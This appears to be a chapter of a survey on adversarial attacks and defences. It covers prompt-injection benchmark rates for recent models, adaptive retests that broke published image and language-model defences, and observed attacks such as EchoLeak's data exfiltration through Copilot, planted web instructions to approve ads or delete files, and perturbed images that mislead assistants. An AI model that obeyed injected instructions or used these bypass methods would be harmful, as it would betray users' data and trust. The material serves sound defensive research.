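Fixed attacks become less useful as tests as developers learn to defend against them. According to the news aggregator TechFeed, Anthropic replaced ART with a newer benchmark because its models had nearly reached the best possible score. OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason.

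### Why the number of attempts matters

A low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker a good chance of succeeding. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 14% after 15 attempts and 63% after 100.

Sending the same text again can help an attacker, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, each against the same model as before, and many failed the second time.

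Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks:

| Attempts | Measured success against Opus 4.5 | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all scenarios are immune and that each attempt in the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of scenarios, and that figure can never exceed 50%. The success rate for one attempt is therefore a poor guide to the rate after many, and testers have to measure both.

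The success rate of attacks can vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

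An attacker can also target many people once each. If an injection works 0.2% of the time and reaches the agents of 100,000 users, it will succeed 200 times on average, even if the attempts are not independent. But the benchmark rates assume an attacker who knows the target's situation, so the rate for a mass mailing would probably be lower.

### Results for models released in 2026

The most comparable recent figures come from Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injections, which uses attacks from its competitions. Each figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. Anthropic published one set of results with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces them. OpenAI published another set with GPT-6 Astra in September.

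| Model | Published by | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different results in the two sets of figures, so the sets are not directly comparable. OpenAI's version used 1,810 attacks, and Anthropic's used 1,130, according to TechFeed. Astra's rate might not fall in the same proportion as Sol's, but if it did, it would be about 6% on Anthropic's version, still three times the rate for Opus 5. Gray Swan tested Astra with OpenAI's safeguards switched on, so the 8.5% is the rate for the model and its safeguards together.

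Both companies report large improvements over their previous models, and these comparisons within a single version of the benchmark are more reliable. But the attacks are fixed, and people designed them to beat earlier models. Gray Swan also gives each developer the competition attacks that succeeded against its own models. A developer that trained on those attacks would do better on this benchmark than against an attacker who used new ones.

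In Anthropic's browser tests, safeguards reduced the success rate per attack attempt against Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched on from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. This test was probably harder than the earlier browser test, in which the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 without safeguards was 8.0%, so the higher rate for Opus 4.8 does not mean that the newer model is weaker. The rate against the older Sonnet 4.6 in the later test was 50.7%.

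The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from Anthropic's system card, that no prompt injection attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Opus 4.8 had also reached zero with safeguards on and reasoning off, so this test can no longer separate the best systems. Rare failures also remain possible. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, up to about 2.3% of all such situations could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. The article also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

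It is unclear whether reasoning before acting makes a model safer. In the browser test with safeguards, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse with reasoning on than with it off. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had succeeded in the competition worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the classifiers that screen conversations in its products. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cyber risks, and better results than earlier models against attackers who adapt over several turns. It acknowledges that the comparison on the fixed set favours Astra, because attacker models wrote those prompts to beat earlier GPT models.

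In another OpenAI test, an agent had a browsing task and access to a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never followed them, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol would do this in ordinary use.

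None of these results came from a group wholly independent of the developers. The competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues comes closest to an independent test, since members of the public made the attacks without knowing which model they faced. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among those tested, helped write the paper, as did researchers from the British and American government institutes for AI security.

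## Repeated tests of published defences

Developers who test their own defences choose the attacks and can stop once the results look good. A retest by other researchers is a stricter check. The testers study how a published defence works and design an attack for it, called an adaptive attack. They keep to the developers' threat model. If the developers claim that a network withstands changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, an attack that needs 16/255 does not refute that claim.

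In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that the designers of a defence have to show that no attack can succeed, while one working attack is enough to show that the defence fails. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts an early retest in which Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

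### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can look strong just because it leaves the attacker without a usable gradient, as defensive distillation did. Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which newer defences did the same:

- **Shattered gradients.** Some part of the defence has no useful slope. If it rounds brightness to the nearest tenth, then 0.61, 0.62 and 0.64 all become 0.6. A tiny change to the input has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero.
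- **Random gradients.** The defence alters each image at random, for example by resizing it. A gradient from one random version may be wrong for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence puts the image through a long chain of computations. If each of 50 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size.

They had a remedy for each. Suppose a defence g cleans up the image before a network f classifies it. The attacker runs the real defence to get the network's answer, but calculates the gradient as if g had left the image unchanged:

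gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x)

The direction is slightly wrong at each step, but g(x) is close to x, so many steps still lead to an adversarial example. For randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random versions, the method that produced the 3D-printed turtle. For long chains, the attacker can restrict the search to images that the chain would leave unchanged, and so doesn't need to calculate a gradient through the chain.

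Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference. The designers had claimed, but not mathematically proved, that these were robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine hid the gradient. The new attacks broke six of these completely and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which still classified 55% of attacked MNIST digits correctly.

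One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues, who designed it, reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255, and 80% when they also trained the network on attacked images. In the retest, these figures fell to 0% and 30%.

Xie and colleagues defended an ImageNet classifier by randomly resizing and padding each image. The strongest attack they tried left it with 32.8% accuracy, and they said an attack over more of the random choices was computationally impossible. A later attack that averaged over those choices reduced the accuracy to zero.

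### Signs of a failed search

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a hidden gradient:

1. An attack with one step works better than an attack with many.
2. An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access.
3. The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the change.
4. Random changes find errors that the gradient attack missed.
5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

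In each case, the search with less freedom or information does at least as well as the one with more, so the stronger search must have missed attacks that work. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Images made to fool a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own attack with full access left it at 80%. The tests of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision described earlier showed the third and fifth signs, although those models had no special defence. The signs may not reveal every hidden gradient, but a reader can often check for them in a paper's results without running any code.

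### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Designers responded by testing more of their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They retested 13 defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, using techniques that other researchers had already published. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail overall.

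The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of them.

| Defence | What it does | Budget | Reported | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each answer a yes-or-no question | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in how they rank the wrong labels | 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Passes on only the strongest signals in each layer | 8/255 | 50% | 0.2% |
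| Mixup inference | Blends the image with other images | 8/255 | about 57% | 44% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses a separate detector for each class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Some of these defences still had fairly high robust accuracy after the retest, but the defence was not always the reason. The network used with Mixup inference scored 42.5% on its own, so nearly all of the apparent gain from Mixup inference disappeared in the retest.

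The ensemble's designers had tested it with a ten-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues removed most of its accuracy by strengthening the same attack. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. They then used a different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original. After a few repeats of this attack, the ensemble misclassified every image.

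A detector by Roth and colleagues took more thought to break. It compared a network's scores for an image with and without added random noise, on the assumption that noise would change the scores more for an adversarial example than for an ordinary image. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each attacked image until its scores, both with and without noise, matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The network then mislabelled every attacked image, and the detector caught none of them. The detector relied on score patterns typical of existing attacks, so it missed an attack that produced ordinary scores.

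Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, and that people have to adapt the attack to each defence. They do not claim that the ideas behind the defences are worthless. ME-Net's classifier, for example, had some resistance even with neither the pixel-deleting step nor adversarial training.

### Adversarial training

The two defences that withstood the 2018 retest both trained the network on attacked images. Madry and colleagues, who designed the better-known version, describe it as a min-max problem:

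minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The inner part is the attacker's problem, finding the change that raises the loss most. The outer part is the trainer's, finding parameters that keep even this worst loss low. In practice, training repeats a loop:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
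2. Attack each image with projected gradient descent, using the network's current parameters.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images.
4. Take the next batch and attack it afresh, because the network has changed.

The loop is expensive. If the attack takes seven steps, each update needs about eight gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for this method on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255. The method survived the retest because this result did not contradict its designers' claim, but the model still mislabelled more than half of the images under attack. The other surviving defence reached 15% with about half that budget. It survived partly because its designers had tested it properly and claimed only 16%.

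Adversarial training probably remained effective because it leaves the gradient usable. The attacks used in training are then nearly as strong as those that testers use later, so the network learns from difficult examples. Several teams lost this advantage by adding a defence that hid the gradient, which weakened the training attacks and made the resulting network less robust. ME-Net with adversarial training scored 32%, while the same type of network scored over 40% with adversarial training alone. Adding k-Winners-Take-All removed almost all of the robustness.

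According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the method still scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on clean images, and gives little protection against kinds of change that the training did not include.

### Standard tests and unfamiliar attacks

Researchers comparing many networks need a test they can run the same way each time. A common choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It combines several different attacks that need no manual tuning, and an image counts as correctly classified only if none of them succeeds. One component, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size, so the tester can't weaken it by choosing a poor one. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

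A combination helps because even a good search can optimise the wrong quantity. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered copies of one image. In the first copy, the correct label's probability fell to 30%, but no other label exceeded 20%, so the attack failed. In the second, the correct label was at 35%, but one wrong label rose to 57%, so the attack succeeded. The usual loss depends only on the correct label's probability and was higher for the first copy (1.20 against 1.06). An attack guided by that loss would therefore select the first copy, even though it failed.

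AutoAttack is a general-purpose attack, so it cannot replace an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence. It tries to fool a classifier and takes no account of a separate detector. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) therefore refined AutoAttack's images to get past a second network as well, one that checks the classifier's answers. They had trained this network on L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, about 57% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the second network. With an L2 attack, 96% did.

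On CIFAR-10, the L2 attack could make larger changes than the L-infinity attacks, as well as a different kind of change. Its budget was 3.0, while the largest L-infinity change allowed had an L2 size of 1.74. On STL-10, whose original photographs have nine times as many pixels, the L2 attack got past the second network 38% of the time, compared with 51% for the L-infinity attacks. The size of the budget probably explains part of the difference.

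Other studies show a clearer conflict between defending against one kind of attack and defending against another. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) tested methods meant to protect against both small pixel changes and shifts in an image's colours. On CIFAR-100, a method called RAMP scored 25.5% against pixel changes but 2.9% against colour shifts, while another, MNG, scored 4.7% and 30.3%. Their own method, which first predicts the kind of attack and then processes the image accordingly, scored 13.6% and 37.4%. An attacker might try to make that prediction wrong, so it would be an obvious target for a retest.

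### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most designers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested with a fixed list of known attacks or a general search program not adapted to the defence.

The defences work in four ways. Some add instructions or markers to the text the model reads. Others train the model on known attacks. A third group, filters, uses a separate model to flag suspicious text. The fourth runs a hidden check, such as testing whether the model can still repeat a secret word after reading untrusted material.

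The retest used programs that write a text, score the defended system's response and revise the text. Nasr and colleagues adapted the scoring to each defence. They checked the successes by hand because a program can learn to get a high score without breaking the defence.

Defences based on training did badly. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, succeeded 2% of the time in its designers' test but 96% of the time in the retest. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed every time. Both were trained on a limited range of attacks, like the text classifiers that learned to resist one set of word substitutions and then failed on others.

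The next table covers prompt injections against simulated agents, which handled tasks such as messaging and travel planning. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search | Adaptive search on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks parts of the text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
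| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. A tester who used only the fixed attacks would have called the model immune. Spotlighting and PIGuard considerably lowered the adaptive search's success rate. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would also break GPT-5 Mini with either defence, but they did not run one. The Protect AI row leaves out some tasks that the attacker could not have completed, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

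PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. A filter that blocks many harmless texts will also block some attacks, so a low attack success rate means little without a measure of how well the agent does its ordinary tasks. These models all date from 2025, so the rates are not estimates for current models.

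### The part played by people

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and the search program both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program, so the program was about as good as a skilled individual. With images, by contrast, simple programs find adversarial examples far better than any person can.

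The competition also reported success rates per attempt, which show whether a defence makes successful attacks rarer even if it does not stop them all. MELON lowered the rate for five of six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. The rate rose for five of six models with PromptGuard. A filter is unlikely to help an attacker, so the rise probably reflects differences in who tried each challenge and how often.

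Carlini is an author of the retests from 2018, 2020 and 2025, and Tramèr of the last two, so the groups behind them overlap. The results do not rest only on their word, because in 2020 the designers of 12 of the 13 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the team published its code.

### Limiting what an agent can do

All 12 defences depend on a model to resist or recognise malicious text. A system-level defence instead limits what the agent can do after it reads such text. In a plan-then-execute design, such as CaMeL by Debenedetti and colleagues, the agent chooses its actions before it sees any untrusted material.

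Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest message from a supplier. The agent plans two actions, opening the message and writing a summary. If the message contains an instruction to send money, the agent cannot follow it, because its plan has no payment step and it cannot add one.

Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their test because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. This protection is stronger than a low measured success rate because it comes from the structure of the system, but it is also narrower. The attacker could still make the summary false. If the plan includes sending the summary to an address given in the message, the attacker could supply the address, unless the system also restricts where such information may go.

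The main drawback of these defences is that they make agents less useful. For example, an agent that has to work through a to-do list cannot plan its actions without reading the list. Nasr and colleagues say that the defences suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. They suggest testing the defences on tasks in which the right actions depend on untrusted material, since such tasks give an attacker a real opportunity.

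### Defences for robots and game players

Among learned policies, the Go programs described earlier have faced the most similar test. Another team trained new attackers that beat KataGo's improved versions.

The tests of robot defences described earlier were less demanding, because the researchers who proposed or chose each defence also tested it. In the *EnvTrap* study, for example, the guard that blocked dangerous actions faced unfamiliar hazards, but nobody searched for inputs that would fool it. An attacker might look for a printed pattern that misleads both the guard and the robot. The guard's results are therefore more like the figures that designers of image defences first reported than like those from the retests.

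A retest on hardware would be slow. The language search allowed up to 800 attempts per scenario. If each attempt took two minutes, a robot would need about 27 hours for one scenario, not counting repairs. Testers could do most of the search in a simulator and then try the best attacks on the real robot.

### How strong an attacker to assume

A company might object that nobody will attack its product the way these testers attacked the defences. Many of the testers could read the network's parameters, and all of them had time, skill and computing power. Real attackers may have much less. Adversarial patterns designed without access to production cars mostly failed when tried on those cars.

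But weaker tests have been unreliable for judging whether a defence works. Seven of the nine defences from 2018, all 13 in the 2020 retest and most of the 12 for language models looked sound under such tests. The designers were not careless, and by 2020 nearly all of them were trying to attack their own defences.

Some defences also failed against attackers who knew less about them. On one model, the search program got past MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with it. People in the competition did not know which defence they faced, if any. When the program succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and the defence, although against filters it also had access to the filter's rating of how suspicious each text was.

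Limits on an attacker's computing power offer little protection. Athalye and colleagues argue that a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that a defence is not robust if a group of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

A retest shows whether a determined attacker can get past a defence, but not how many people will try. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks, and an operator who faces many of these may find a filter useful despite its false alarms. A filter would be a poor choice as the only protection for an agent that can move money, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

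## Attacks observed on deployed systems

Evidence about attacks on systems in public use comes in three grades:

- In a live test, researchers attack a product that the public uses. This can prove that the product fails, but nobody hostile was involved.
- A reported vulnerability is a flaw that someone has found and the vendor has confirmed, with no known victim.
- A real attack comes from someone who wants to cheat, steal or do damage. It may fail, so an attempt does not prove that anyone came to harm.

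The tests on purchased cars described earlier were live tests.

### Altered photographs and commercial assistants

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, published by a team at ETH Zurich in May 2026, describes an attack that exploits users' assumption that an assistant usually perceives the same picture they do. The team altered images so that people still saw the original while the model perceived something else and answered based on that. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not have helped, because its answers broke no rule.

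The attack has four steps:

1. Choose a source image for people to see and a target for the model to perceive. The target can be another picture or a short phrase.
2. Take several public versions of CLIP's image encoder.
3. Use projected gradient descent to change the source image until these encoders represent it much as they represent the target.
4. Give the altered image to the commercial model with an ordinary question.

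With f₁ to f_k for the encoders, step 3 searches for the image x that solves

maximise the sum over i of cos(fᵢ(x), fᵢ(target)), with every pixel value within ε of the source

The team usually set ε to 8/255 and ran 15,000 steps. They had no access to the commercial models' parameters, and they used old techniques to show how little an attacker needs.

In one experiment, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Apollo 11 moon landing, towards the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times whether each photograph was authentic. In another, they altered photographs of ten public figures, each towards the other nine, and asked the models to identify the person.

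| Model | Called the event fake | Named the chosen wrong person | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not given | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not given | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | refuses to identify people | refuses to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
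| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | refuses to identify people | refuses to identify people |

The team's main tables give no baseline rates for the unaltered photographs. Some models may fail to recognise some of these people even without the attack, so the last column probably overstates its effect. The rate at which models name the chosen wrong person is better evidence, because a model would rarely name that person by accident.

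Researchers tested Google's image generator by asking it to make new pictures from photographs of faces. In the control tests, it refused every request that used an unaltered photograph of one of ten public figures and accepted every request that used an AI-generated face. The researchers then altered each public figure's photograph towards each of ten generated faces. The generator accepted 86% of these 100 images, and the researchers estimate from a small sample that most of the resulting pictures showed the public figure exactly. They suggest that the check on the request relies on the encoder's representation, while the part that draws the picture follows the visible content.

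Two commercial filters for explicit images flagged ten explicit photographs with an average confidence above 98%, but they flagged none of 100 altered copies of those photographs.

The attack can also produce dangerous advice. The team altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, using a picture of a prenatal supplement as the target. Five models called the drug safe during pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct warning.

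This case needed a budget of 32/255, because the models can read the words on a package. Text also protected the models when the team altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, and the attack failed on every model. Long answers sometimes included the name of what the model had misidentified the product as, which could alert the user, and the changes left faint visible traces. The team also chose the images by hand, although a real attacker could do the same and test the results privately before posting one.

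The researchers tested a shopping agent, ChatGPT Atlas, on a screenshot of Amazon results in which they had replaced one product's picture. This test did not take place under live conditions, because the altered picture did not have to get through Amazon's own systems.

They reported their findings to xAI, which runs Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing, but received no reply. They describe no malicious use of the method.

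### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a reported vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's e-mails and documents. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* describes how a single e-mail could make Copilot leak anything in its current context, including the chat history and files it had fetched. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May.

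The programmer Willison (2025) compares EchoLeak with flaws already found in a dozen products. In those cases, an injected instruction makes the assistant collect private data and put them in the address of a link. When the user clicks the link, the data reach the attacker's server. Aim Labs reports that EchoLeak required no particular action by the user, so a careful employee could not have prevented it by avoiding suspicious links.

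The attack also had to defeat several safeguards, one after another. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, lists a classifier that Microsoft had built to detect injected instructions and a measure that removed links.

CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, neither of which measures whether anyone used the flaw. Microsoft scored the flaw higher because it judged that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data as well as read it.

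The evidence that nobody exploited the flaw is fairly good but indirect. Aim Labs reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. Microsoft hosts Copilot itself, so it was well placed to look for signs of an attack, but it also had an interest in finding none. The American cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation in its record of 14 June 2025, only three days after the flaw became public. Aim Labs had an interest too, since it offers a product against this type of attack.

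### Hostile instructions on web pages

People plant instructions for AI systems on public web pages. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google researchers searched for typical phrases in Common Crawl, a web archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. They had Gemini classify the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. Many early matches were harmless articles about prompt injection.

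Most of the remaining instructions were pranks or attempts to keep AI agents away or promote a business. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were commands for the reader's assistant to delete files. Google considers the deletion commands unlikely to work and found few signs of the advanced methods researchers had published.

The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The search was also more likely to find crude attacks, because a skilled attacker could avoid the search phrases. It covered hardly any social media and no private e-mail, where an attacker could target a particular victim.

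Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page advertising "military glasses" that contained 24 hidden instructions for any AI system reviewing the advertisement (*Fooling AI Agents*, 2026). All of them were meant to get the advertisement approved. The page's author hid them in different ways, so that one might work if the others failed.

Unit 42 presents this as the first real case of an advertiser bypassing AI review, but says it knows of no confirmed success against a working review system. The case therefore proves hostile intent but not harm. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so its "critical" category can include commands that never worked.

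Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports a separate search by the security company Forcepoint. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

### Phishing and spam

The best evidence of successful real attacks concerns fraudulent e-mail. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied messages that had passed the security filters of five companies. The companies receive over 60 million e-mails a month. Filters stop 17%, and employees report about 14,000 of the rest as suspicious. Experts confirmed 5,181 reported messages as malicious between January and October 2024, and 1,551 of those led to a working page with a fake login form.

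The attackers mainly hid evidence from the filters:

- Some put the web address in a QR code, so that the employee would open the page on a phone outside the company's protection.
- Some built pages that show harmless content to an automated scanner and the fake login form to a person.
- Many registered their web addresses well before sending the e-mail, since filters distrust new ones. The median wait was about 24 days.

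The waiting probably had limited benefit, because several security firms treat an address as new for 90 days and only 102 of the 522 addresses were older than that.

These are doubtful examples of adversarial attacks on deep learning. The attackers altered an input so that an automated system would make a mistake, but e-mail filters combine many checks, and the study does not establish that a neural network made the error. A scanner that receives a harmless page may even classify it correctly, much as a speech recogniser correctly transcribes an ultrasonic command.

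In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied a phishing detector that uses deep learning. A security company gave them data on about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers closely examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks known for decades. The paper has a public archive of 100 of these evasive pages.

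They found no sign that any attacker had used gradients. However, the sample contained only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A successful optimised attack could make a detector confident that a page is harmless, and the experts would never have seen that page. The team accepts that it cannot prove that no attacker used gradients, and writes in its poster on the study that real attackers may compute them, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

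### Why attackers use cheap tricks

Many products would block an optimised attack before it reached a neural network. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detection system. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as thousands of similar queries, and need not use machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may not learn which message caused a block. The query attacks on image classifiers described earlier need thousands of immediate answers.

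Attackers can use expertise in place of computation. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so an attack that uses few queries may still take a lot of human work.

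Researchers have mostly ignored how much money and time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argues that building a tool that produces varied attacks with no common trace takes more resources than optimising an adversarial example.

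Practitioners seem to share this view. Grosse and colleagues surveyed people who work with machine learning about its security, and named their 2022 paper after one reply, "Why do so?" Apruzzese and colleagues write that practitioners did not regard most attacks in the research literature as a problem. This lack of concern is better evidence of practitioners' priorities than of their systems' safety, since a company that does not look for such attacks is unlikely to notice one.

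More recent papers repeat the claim without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the claim to network intrusion detection systems, citing earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues. It adds that attackers rarely have access to such a system's parameters and that outsiders are not meant to query it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that real attacks could still involve optimisation even though they do not use gradients, since an attacker could search by making random changes to a file.

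Assistants that answer questions about images may give attackers a new reason to optimise their inputs. The ETH Zurich team points out that a crude sticker or an unusual input has often been enough, because it did not have to convince a person. But someone spreading a false story through an assistant needs a picture that looks normal to the user. Public encoders now make such pictures fairly easy to produce, so the attacker habits that Apruzzese and colleagues observed in 2022 may not last.

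### Cars, robots and missing reports

Researchers carried out all the attacks on cars and robots described earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm and near-harm caused by AI systems, and found no incident in any field that stemmed from an adversarial example. That search is now several years old, and the newer investigations by Google, Unit 42, and Boulila and colleagues covered web pages and e-mail, where an attack on a car's camera would not appear. None of this evidence includes a confirmed malicious attack on the perception of a car or robot.

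That is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. For an attack to become a known incident, someone has to notice the failure, work out that an attacker caused it, and publish the finding. If q is the chance that all three happen, then

chance of no reports after N attacks = (1 − q)^N

If people notice 20% of attacks, identify the cause in 5% of those, and publish half of the cases they identify, then q is 0.5%. The chance of no reports would be 61% after 100 attacks and below 1% after 1,000. With these invented figures, a lack of reports would be strong evidence against thousands of attacks but very weak evidence against a few dozen.

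Identifying an attack as the cause of a failure is probably the hardest step. If a strip of tape makes a car misread a speed limit, the attacker can remove the tape before anyone inspects the sign. Even a saved camera image may not prove an attack, because cars also misread signs without one. A bank whose face check accepts an impostor may record the case only as identity theft. An assistant that follows a hidden instruction may not mention it, so the victim has no reason to look for an attack.

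Where many people are looking for attacks, a lack of reports is stronger evidence that attacks are rare. Security companies examine suspicious e-mails every day and sell protection against what they find, so they are able to spot a new method and have a reason to publicise it. Simple tricks still work in phishing, which is reasonable evidence that most phishers do not need anything more elaborate. For some robots, there may be no reported attacks only because there is little to attack yet. Surgeons do not yet use the learned policies that researchers disrupted on a surgical robot, so nobody has had the chance to attack one during an operation.
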